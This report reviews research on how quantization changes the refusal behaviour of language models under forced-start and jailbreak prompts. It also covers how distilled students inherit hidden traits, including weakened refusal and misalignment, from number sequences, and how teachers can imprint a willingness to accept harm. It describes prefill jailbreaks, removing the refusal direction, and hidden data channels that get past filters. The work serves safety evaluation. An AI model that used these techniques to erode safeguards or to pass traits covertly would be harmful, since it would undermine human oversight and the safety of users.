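In the main test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and made it continue a compliant reply whose first eight tokens were already written. A chat model's first few tokens mostly determine whether it refuses, so this "forced start" tests how easily someone can get past the refusal. The eight tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed and were the same for every build of that model.

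An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, a shift of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya, the only human rater, labelled the replies without knowing which build had written them, and those labels gave a much larger shift of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave 11.0 points. The gap between the judge and Kaya probably comes from replies that hit the 128-token limit, many of which open like a refusal and are cut off soon after they begin to comply. The judge tended to count only harmful content already in the text, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. All three measurements show an increase at 4 bits, but its size could be anywhere from a few points to thirty.

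The other two models did not shift under a forced start. Kaya then let the models open their own replies to jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, running an exploratory test on 200 prompts and a confirmatory test on 400 different ones. In the confirmatory test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The drop was about the same when Kaya tripled the length limit, but smaller, at 5.0 points, on a separate set of harmful requests.

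Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% at full precision, but it refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before. So although the build may look safer, it seems to react more to a prompt's style without being any better at recognising harm. The comparison of refusal rates was not in the registered plan, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the drop itself.

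Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on the 200 exploratory prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new prompts, a difference that was not significant after correction. The build also refused harmless jailbreak-style requests 8.6 points less often and complied 3.8 points more often on the separate set of harmful requests. All these differences are toward more compliance, so the effect of quantization on Qwen3-4B remains unresolved.

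Whether a 4-bit build shifted depended as much on the setting as on the model. Qwen2.5-3B shifted only with a forced start, and Llama shifted only when it opened its own reply. The two settings use different prompts, so Kaya also ran the 400 jailbreak prompts with each reply forced to start with "Sure, here is". Llama's shift disappeared, which suggests that it depends on Llama choosing its own opening words.

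### Counting the prompts that changed

Every comparison in the study is paired, meaning that both builds answer the same prompts. For Llama on the 400 jailbreak prompts, the published totals give these counts:

| | 4-bit build complies | 4-bit build does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision complies | 126 | 54 |
| Full precision does not comply | 13 | 207 |

The builds agree on 333 of the 400 prompts, so only the other 67 affect the difference in their compliance rates. On 54 of these only the full-precision model complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. The 4-bit build's compliance rate is therefore lower by (54 - 13)/400, or 10.3 percentage points.

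If quantization had no effect on the rate, each of the 67 changed prompts would be equally likely to go either way. The expected split would be about 33 to 34, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 54 is five standard deviations above the expected count. McNemar's exact test gives a probability of about 1 in 2.2 million for a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because prompts that every build would refuse, or every build would answer, no longer add noise. The standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points. It would be about 3.4 if the same two rates had come from two separate sets of 400 prompts.

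### Why the comparison needs an 8-bit build

Some of those 67 prompts would have changed labels even if quantization had no net effect. Kaya uses "churn" to mean the share of prompts whose label changes, and measured how much of it comes from disturbances that should not matter.

An 8-bit build is a more useful comparison here than a rerun of the full-precision weights. The models always picked their most probable next token, so 100 repeated replies matched word for word in both models that Kaya checked. The 8-bit build goes through the same conversion and software as the 4-bit build, but its rounding error is tiny, and the probability it gives to ordinary reference text hardly differs from the original's. Yet under a forced start, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's 8-bit replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the originals exactly. A tiny change in the weights can change one early token,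 which then affects the rest of the reply. If the model was nearly as likely to comply as to refuse, the label may change in either direction.

| Forced start, 562 prompts | Labels changed at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits | Labels changed at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | -1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | -1.2 | 8.0% | -1.6 |

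Llama's 4-bit build was labeled differently from the original on 104 prompts, 52 in each direction, so its refusal rate stayed the same. The 52 prompts that the original refused and the 4-bit build answered are therefore not evidence that quantization weakened refusal. A tester needs to measure the net shift and compare it with the shift in a build that should have none.

However, an 8-bit build is a good baseline only if its shift from the original model is close to zero, which the tester has to check. According to *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), which used a keyword detector for refusals, Phi-3.5-mini had a refusal erosion rate of 8% at 8 bits and 10% at 4 bits. Comparing only those two builds would have hidden most of the loss. In Kaya's study, an 8-bit Llama build made with llama.cpp complied 2.8 points less often than its original, though the difference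 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### What a margin of five points allows

To show that two builds are equivalent, a tester chooses beforehand the largest shift that would not matter, called the equivalence margin, and shows that the true shift is probably smaller. Kaya set the margin at 5 points either way and counted two builds as equivalent if the whole 90% interval of the shift fell inside it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a test with very few prompts would rarely detect a difference even if there were one.

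Under a forced start, the interval for Llama's 4-bit build ran from -3.0 to +3.0 by the judge's labels, so the build passes. By the human labels, the estimate was also close to zero, but the interval ran from -9.1 to +10.7, which was too wide for Kaya to claim equivalence.

A 5-point margin is too wide for a model that almost never complies, though it is reasonable for one that complies with a third of the prompts. With no tokens forced, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the 562 requests at full precision and 4.3% at 4 bits. The 95% interval for the increase, 1.2 to 4.3 points, lies inside the margin, so the builds would count as equivalent. Yet the 4-bit build complied more than two and a half times as often, and the difference is statistically significant. A safety claim about a rare behaviour needs a margin stated relative to the original rate, or one much smaller than 5 points.

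### Changing the rounding error on purpose

A real shift might reflect a leaning in the model, so that any disturbance of a certain size would push it the same way, or its direction might depend on the particular rounding error. Kaya distinguished these cases by building models with artificial errors.

Take the weight of 0.234 from the earlier example, which 4-bit rounding turned into 0.2. Its rounding error is -0.034. Kaya calculated this error for every weight that the 4-bit build rounds, and then made full-precision models with altered versions of it:

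1. The real error, added back to the original weights, gives 0.2 again. This checks that the shift comes from the numbers themselves and not from the 4-bit storage format.
2. The mirrored error has the opposite sign, so the weight becomes 0.268.
3. The halved and doubled errors give 0.217 and 0.166.
4. Shuffled errors move between the 64 weights of a group. The group contains exactly the same errors, but -0.034 now belongs to some other weight.
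5. Gaussian errors are random numbers drawn from a bell curve and scaled so that each row of weights changes by the same total amount as under rounding.

The table has the results for the two cases with a shift, in percentage points of compliance compared with full precision.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Real error added to the original weights | +4.8 | -10.7 |
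| Halved error | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Doubled error | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Mirrored error | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three versions | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian errors, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | -1.1 |

Random errors moved Qwen2.5-3B in both directions, with an average shift close to zero, and the mirrored error moved both models the opposite way from the real one. If the models simply tended to shift one way, all of these errors would have moved them in the same direction as the real error, and the random ones about as far. Halving the real error made the shift smaller and doubling it made the shift larger, roughly in proportion. The size of the error therefore matters for a given pattern, but size alone does not predict whether a build will comply more, less or the same.

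The evidence is less clear for Llama. Its shuffled errors all lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average, which is nearly half of the real shift. The part of the shift that reverses with the error is half the gap between the real and mirrored builds, or 7.0 points. The remaining 3.3 points do not reverse, so up to a third of Llama's shift could come from a general tendency for errors to lower compliance. Neither mirrored build differs significantly from full precision on its own, and six random errors per model are a small sample. Kaya's conclusion holds for most of the shift but may not hold for all of it.

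*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple random noise in a model's weights or activations can substantially weaken its safety training. This seems to conflict with Kaya's result, in which the effects of random errors averaged to nothing. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Kaya matched the random errors to the size of real 4-bit rounding errors, and notes that Liu and colleagues did not match theirs to a quantizer. Averaging over random noise cancels only the effects that reverse when the error changes sign, and the remaining effects could well grow with the noise. Liu and colleagues propose adding a short stage after safety training that scores the model under random disturbances of its weights and adjusts the most sensitive layers.

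Other quantization methods produce different errors, and Kaya found that their effects differ too. On Qwen2.5-3B, an AWQ build shifted by 4.8 points under a forced start, much like the default build. Llama had dropped by 10.3 points in the default build but rose by only 1.0 point with AWQ. The Q4_K_M build from llama.cpp shifted neither model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. A GPTQ build of Llama complied 5.2 points less often than the original, whereas in Kadadekar's audit the refusal rate of a GPTQ build of the same model fell by 21 points. Both are 4-bit GPTQ builds, but they were made with different software and tested on different prompts.

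### Why a likelihood check can miss the shift

People who quantize models often check the result by measuring the probability it assigns to ordinary text. Kaya measured this on the full-precision model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Llama's 4-bit build lost the least probability of the three models, 0.038 nats (natural-log units) per token, yet it had the largest shift on the jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit floating-point format MXFP4 lost more than any other format in every model, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour under a forced start unchanged.

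Llama's build with half the rounding error is the most useful case. It lost 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about half a percent, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, yet the model was already 5.8 points less compliant. The loss is averaged over every token of harmless replies, which contain no decisions about whether to help with something harmful. An internal measurement did not do much better, since several builds moved along the refusal direction without any change in behaviour.

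### Decisions close to a tie

Ferrara's account of margins assumes that rounding adds random noise to them. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, in an August 2026 study of 16 language models, propose that rounding mostly shrinks them. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can be compressed, they describe the margin after rounding as

m' ≈ c · m + b

where m is the margin before rounding, and c and b are constants fitted to the data, with c usually below one. The fit predicts how many decisions flip. As an illustration, suppose c is 0.7 and b is -0.5. A margin of 4 becomes 2.3, and the decision stands. A margin of 0.5 becomes -0.15, and the model now prefers the other option. Every decision with an original margin below about 0.71 would flip. Kaya adds that in the same study rounding affects some kinds of decision more than others.

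The shrinking does not appear in every model. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to its own model, which chooses among listed options instead of writing text, and found c between 0.95 and 1.01. Rounding there subtracted a roughly constant amount from every margin, from almost nothing at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise grew as the number of bits fell. Small margins flip most often under any of these accounts, so the practical result is similar. Hua and colleagues also found that answers the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

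Reward models, which score answers and often serve as judges, can have these flips with almost no change in accuracy. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded a reward model with 1 billion weights to 4 bits. Its accuracy on 2,985 comparisons went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. In one family of models, the share of decisions that flipped under the same method fell from 6.8% at 0.6 billion weights to 1.2% at 8 billion, because larger models had fewer decisions close to a tie. This suggests that larger chat models have less churn than Kaya's three, though it is weak evidence about the net shift.

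Quantization may also have affected Kaya's measurements, because the judge was itself a 4-bit build of a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Shewale and colleagues found that one 4-bit method changed 6.4% of the decisions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 judge with almost no change in its accuracy. Kaya used the same judge for every build, so its mistakes should not favour one build over another unless differences in the builds' writing affect its decisions. The human labels partly check for this, but only for the forced start.

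Margins also depend on how familiar the prompt is. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on the kinds of question the model had trained on and 21.4% on exam questions from public benchmarks. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions. A developer who tests a quantized build only on familiar scenarios could therefore underestimate how often rounding changes its decisions in use.

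### Re-testing a rare behaviour

Kaya's models complied with 18% and 45% of the prompts in the two settings where a shift appeared, so a few hundred prompts were enough to find it. Much of what an alignment assessment looks for is far less common. For two separate samples of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of misbehavior in the original and the build. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the original misbehaves in 0.1% of scenarios and the build in 0.2%. The squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.000999 + 0.001996 = 0.002995, and the squared difference is 0.000001. That gives about 23,500 scenarios for each build.

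By the same calculation, a tester needs about 200 scenarios per build to tell a 10% failure rate from 20%, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. Each time the original's rate falls by a factor of ten, detecting a doubling takes about ten times as many scenarios. Anthropic's sandbox test had 1,800. With that many, a tester would expect about two failures from an original that fails 0.1% of the time and about four from a build that fails twice as often, and a difference that small often arises by chance.

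Pairing can reduce the number of tests needed, but perhaps not by much. About 7,850 pairs are enough if the build fails wherever the original fails and also in some new scenarios, but pairing makes almost no difference if the two fail in mostly different scenarios. The churn in the 8-bit builds suggests that small disturbances do change which scenarios a model fails, so a tester can't count on 7,850 pairs being enough.

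Mistakes by the judge are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, then in 23,500 replies from the original it would raise about 235 false alarms alongside 23 or 24 real failures. Telling the builds apart by the judge's counts would then take about 180,000 replies from each. Kaya's judge agreed with the human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. That is enough agreement to detect a shift of 6 or 10 points, but detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would require people to check the flagged replies.

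A 4-bit shift is easier to measure in conditions where the behaviour is common. Forcing the first eight tokens of the reply did this for Qwen2.5-3B, raising its harmful replies at full precision from 1.6% to 18.0%. But a result from a forced start may not hold when the model opens its own replies. Llama's result did not shift at all with a forced start but dropped by 10.3 points without one, a change this method would have missed.

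A tester could also measure margins on the original model and test mostly the scenarios where it came close to misbehaving. *Sirius-Tiamat* recommends something similar for checking a compressed model on its user's own inputs. This works less well for models that write text. For one such judge model, Shewale and colleagues predicted from the margins that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because many flips happened at margins that looked safe. Some misconduct also unfolds over a long series of actions, with no single choice whose margin the tester could measure.

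Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted a rate significantly after correction. That is sensible advice for refusal, but the results don't yet support it for rare misconduct. The interval for Llama's 8-bit build on the jailbreak prompts runs from -3.8 to +1.0 points, which is too wide to detect a behaviour rising from 0.1% to 0.5% of cases.

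## Number sequences that passed a teacher's preference to its student

A quantized build has the tested model's weights, with rounding errors, but a distilled student learns from what its teacher writes. The student can pick up traits that aren't apparent in that text, so checking the training data may not keep out an unwanted trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone, after which the copy also preferred owls.

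This effect is called subliminal learning: a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. It also happened when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of number sequences, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

### How the experiment works

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, through a fine-tuning service that is no longer available. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, and extended it to other traits. They followed the same steps for each model.

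1. They gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) telling it that it loves a particular animal, actor or politician. The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. The teacher received the start of a number sequence and a request for up to ten more numbers between 0 and 999. It wrote 30,000 replies.
3. A filter threw out every reply that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers. The researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
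4. They trained the original model, without the special prompt, on those 10,000 replies. This is the student.
5. They trained a control student in the same way on numbers from the model with no special prompt.
6. They asked both students 50 differently worded questions, such as a request to name a favourite animal in one word, 100 times each.

The researchers included the control student because training on any numbers might change what a model says about animals. Apart from chance, only the teacher's prompt can cause a difference between the two students. To measure the variation due to chance, the researchers trained each student with five random seeds.

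### Strong in Qwen, almost absent in Ministral

In the most striking result, the Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, although nothing in the training data was about politics. The control student named him in about 0.06%.

Preferences for politicians passed to the student more strongly than preferences for animals. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait.

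The Qwen students also changed in unintended ways. In the animal tests, the share of answers that only named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50%, and many of the other answers expressed the trait in the wrong format. In the politician tests, the original Qwen and the control student declined to name a favourite 20 to 25% of the time, and the trained students declined less often. So the number sequences also weakened a mild form of refusal, which is more relevant to an alignment assessment than a preference for pandas.

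Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested chess moves. The teacher continued real opening lines, and the student trained on its moves. Preferences still passed, but more weakly than with numbers, and the gap was largest in Qwen. Some of that weakness may be noise, because the filter checked only the notation of the moves, not whether they were legal, and even an ordinary model rarely wrote a fully legal continuation. In the number experiments, shorter numbers strengthened the effect for every animal except the panda. The researchers had expected the opposite, since one digit has less room for a signal than three.

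A careful reader probably could not have spotted the problem in the data. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the sequences of the teacher that preferred pandas from the control's, and it reached an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.

Researchers can still detect the preference in the number sequences if they use the right model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that made the sequences most probable for Qwen. In 18 of 20 attempts, the search produced a readable prompt that named the preferred animal. The search also worked on some data sets that had not changed the student. When the researchers changed the training, for example by adjusting only the student's table of word representations,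 models that had seemed immune picked up the preference. Ministral's near-zero result may therefore reflect how it was trained, and I would not call the model safe from the effect on that evidence alone.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

The basic explanation needs only a little calculus. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start. The teacher takes one small training step towards some objective, such as liking owls, and that step changes its weights by d. Now pick any inputs, which can have nothing to do with owls, and write the model's outputs on them as one long list f. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small step,

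f(θ₀ + d) - f(θ₀) ≈ J d

The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss is -JᵀJd. Training moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η,

student's first step = η JᵀJ d

Multiplying this step by d shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

d · (η JᵀJ d) = η |J d|² ≥ 0

Because a square is never negative, the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs were. The teacher's step d went downhill on the owl objective. If the teacher's learning rate was ε, the student's step changes that objective by about -(η/ε)|Jd|², so the student's preference for owls also increases slightly or stays the same.

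Suppose a model has two weights and one output. The teacher's step is d = (0.1, 0.2), and the output rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and 1 per unit of the second, so J = (3, 1). The teacher's output then rises by Jd = 0.5. The student's step is proportional to (1.5, 0.5), and its dot product with d is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is 0.5 squared. The student moves mostly along the first weight and the teacher mostly along the second, so the student gets a distorted copy of the teacher's change. If J were (2, -1) instead, Jd would be zero, and the student would learn nothing because the two models would give the same output.

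Language models usually train on the Kullback-Leibler divergence or sampled text instead of squared error. The divergence puts a weighting between Jᵀ and J that cannot make the result negative. Sampled text gives the same step on average, but with noise.

The argument depends on both models starting from the same weights and on the steps being small. If the starting weights differ, the student has a different Jacobian, most of the difference between the outputs is unrelated to d, and the square disappears. The steps must be small because J changes as the weights change.

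Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, stress that the proof covers only the student's first update. Real training takes thousands of updates, and a student can fit its teacher's outputs while its weights move in directions that don't affect the trait. In their small networks, as the teacher moved further from the starting point it shared with the student, the student at first learned more and then learned less.

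In their second experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the clean network and learned to match the teacher only on digits, so it could inherit the confusion only if the change also affected the teacher's outputs on digits. In a narrow fully connected network, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher did. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, whereas nearly all of it did in simulated quantum networks, their main subject.

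Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach the same non-negative result in a different way. They study a digit classifier with extra outputs that have no task. A student trained only to match those extra outputs on random noise learns to recognise digits. The researchers find that the guarantee fails over many steps, though some of the pull towards the teacher remains.

### Divergence tokens and drift along a trait

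The derivation does not quite fit the reproduction, because van der Weijden and colleagues only gave their teachers a system prompt. The teachers' weights did not change, so d was zero.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a version of this explanation for teachers whose preference comes from a prompt. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has close to the same effect as adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, the numbers it generated passed the preference to the student. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the numbers passed on almost none of it. Training on the numbers put a similar vector into the student, and undoing that change removed more than half of the preference.

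This also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never made Qwen name the animal, and no student learned to prefer it.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced the signal to a few tokens in the number sequences. A teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would choose the same next token at most positions, but at a few they would differ, for example writing a 7 instead of a 2. Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect disappears when the student's training skips them. A filter that looks for meaning can't find them, because a 7 has no more to do with cats or owls than a 2 does. Finding them requires running the teacher with a different trait and comparing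 the tokens it would choose.

A third account describes how these small signals add up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure each reply r by its preference gap:

G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) - average of log P(r | neutral prompts)

A positive gap means that the reply is more likely with the biased prompt. For example, if a list of ten numbers has a log-probability of -40.0 with the owl prompt and an average of -40.3 with neutral ones, its gap is 0.3. Some of the teacher's replies have negative gaps, but the average over many replies is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative and is above zero whenever the prompt changes the distribution of replies.

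Each reply with a positive gap tends to nudge the student along the trait direction, while other effects of training move it at random. The student drifts towards the trait if the nudges add up to more than the random movements. At the start of training, a single reply's gap was a poor predictor of the movement that reply caused, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu, Dong and colleagues sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

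Deleting a few suspicious examples probably won't help much, because the trait comes from a slight bias across thousands of them. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead penalised the student during training whenever it moved too far along the trait direction. With a malicious teacher, a Qwen student trained on number sequences gave misaligned replies 29.5% of the time, against 0% for the original model. The penalty cut this to 6.4% without hurting the student's performance on the number task. But the developer has to know which trait to look for. A Llama student trained the same way hardly changed its behaviour even without the penalty.

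### How much of a weakened refusal gets through

Most of these experiments transfer a preference for an animal. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) instead studied refusal, which safety testers measure. They weakened it in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, by subtracting varying amounts of the refusal direction from the activations. The weakened models answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students with the same base model were trained on the answers that were not garbled. A control student was trained on the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 judged responses to 100 harmful requests.

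They define the transfer ratio as the rise in harmful answers in the student, divided by the rise in the teacher:

τ = (student's rate - control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate - normal teacher's rate)

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. After the strongest weakening, the Qwen teacher answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, and the control student answered 6%. The ratio is (60 - 6)/(92 - 4), or 0.61.

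| Strength of weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | | 1% | 2% | |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | -0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Qwen students absorbed some of the damage at every strength in the table, but Llama-2 students stayed about as safe as the control while their teacher's rate climbed to 45%. They then absorbed 25 to 32% of the damage once the teacher had nearly stopped refusing. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the signal up to a point. They tested only two models with one round of distillation, so this is a guess.

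The exact ratios are uncertain. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the Qwen student's 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, and at the highest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's answers in the test were garbled. The training data was also ordinary prose, not number sequences. König and colleagues removed broken answers but did not filter out signs of the trait, so a student may have learned from a visible change in tone, such as fewer caveats, as well as from anything hidden. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden channel, but the setup is closer to how people distil models. A developer who checked that every prompt was harmless would still have ended up with a student that answered 60% of harmful requests.

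### Which derivatives are exposed

The evidence is clearest for students that are the same size as their teacher and start from the same base model. Such students are common. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an open base model fine-tuned on text from its own chat version. The starting weights apparently don't have to match exactly, because König's students were trained on top of 4-bit copies of the base and still inherited the weakness.

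The effect may also depend on the training method. Nearly all the open-model experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaks at certain ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and disappears when all the weights are trained. Blank and colleagues likewise found no change in preference under full training in three models. A developer who retrains all of a student's weights may therefore be at less risk than one would expect from the headline numbers. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service trained that model, so I don't think the effect can yet be attributed entirely to LoRA.

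A smaller model with its own weights is less exposed. The teacher's step d is not defined for a model with a different number of weights, so the argument about squares does not apply. In the experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, Qwen students with 7 billion weights gave misaligned replies 45.2% of the time after training on selected sequences from a malicious Qwen teacher, and 0% of the time after training on sequences from a malicious Gemma teacher with 12 billion weights. The Gemma teacher differed from the students in both family and size, so the test can't separate the two effects. Broader kinds of text can sometimes carry a trait between families. A small model made by cutting layers out of a large one is an in-between case, since it starts with some of the teacher's weights, and none of these experiments tested one.

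A teacher can also influence a student by scoring its outputs, as in on-policy distillation. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden preference can reach a student that trains only on its own text and receives one score from the judge for each output. The effect appeared in some settings but not others, and the researchers did not detect it when the judge came from a different model.

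The mechanism does not favour bad traits. The derivation works for any objective, and Blank and colleagues found that students pick up even random vectors that correspond to no trait. Useful skills also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% correct at counting letters, a little under half of the way to the teacher's 95.2%. If a well-behaved teacher passes on its good behaviour at a similar rate, a student from the same base should move towards what the assessment found, but there is no reason to expect it to match the teacher, and it will also move towards any flaw that the assessment missed.

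An assessment of a model may not apply to that model when it is used as a teacher. Van der Weijden's teacher with a preference for Trump was ordinary Qwen with a few extra sentences in its prompt. The usual assessment of Qwen, without those sentences, would have correctly found no such preference. The student has the preference in its weights and doesn't need the prompt to show it. Developers often give a model special instructions when they use it to generate training data, so an assessor who wants to vouch for the student would need to test the teacher with those instructions in place.

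Traits can also survive several rounds of distillation. Vo and colleagues built chains of ten students in Qwen2.5-7B, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on the previous model's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% of them, and the tenth in 21.1%. They chose two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

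Whether a tester sees the trait depends on the system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, yet their activations were still shifted towards the owl-loving teachers on every question. In a similar result from Nief and colleagues, a student trained with the default prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A tester who ran the student only without its default prompt would have seen little or no sign of the trait that users who kept the prompt would get.

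## Science questions that changed how readily students accepted harm to people

The experiments with number sequences suggested that a teacher's traits rarely reach a student with different weights, but they can when the teacher writes worked answers instead of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a large model to weigh human injury differently and had both answer the same science questions. They then trained small models with different weights on the answers. Both groups of small models got better at science, but the group trained on one version's answers accepted risks to people more often than the other group. Tang and Yen call this kind of shift imprinting.

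### Two teachers that a refusal test could not tell apart

Both teachers began as Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios that stop at a decision, each with one cautious ending and one that accepts harm. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the model either delays it until the risk is gone or goes ahead because two percent is low enough. During training, they altered the model's activations at one layer to push it away from the intended ending, and adjusted the weights until it preferred that ending anyway. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers trained on the same text, with the intended ending switched.

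The researchers also trained a control version on 22 choices about formatting, such as whether to give a distance in metres or feet. They added this control because of a pilot study. In the pilot, a model trained to agree or disagree with statements about personality became more willing to accept harm, and a model trained on neutral statements in the same format showed 68% of that shift when it answered without reasoning first.

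Tang and Yen tested the teachers on the benchmark from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario gives the model a manager's job, a target and two options. One option meets the target at some risk to people, and the other protects them but misses the target. For example, faster delivery routes might cut delivery times by half but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The text also pressures the model to accept the risk by noting that the harm would be hard to trace or that competitors already do the same. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. A control set, in which only cheap, replaceable objects are at risk, identifies models that avoid every kind of loss.

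The original Qwen3-32B scored 50.6% on harm avoidance. The harm-accepting teacher scored 24.9%, the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3%, and the formatting control 48.6%. Most of the difference between the two teachers therefore comes from the harm-accepting one, which scored about 26 points below the original, while the harm-avoiding teacher scored about 6 points above it.

The teachers' refusals hardly changed. The original model complied with 4.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%. On SORRY-Bench, a second refusal benchmark, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 30.7% of requests and the harm-avoiding teacher with 31.4%. None of the changes from the original was statistically significant. A developer who tested the harm-accepting teacher only on refusal would have concluded it was as safe as the original, although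 it was half as likely to protect people in the scenarios.

### Training data with nothing unsafe in it

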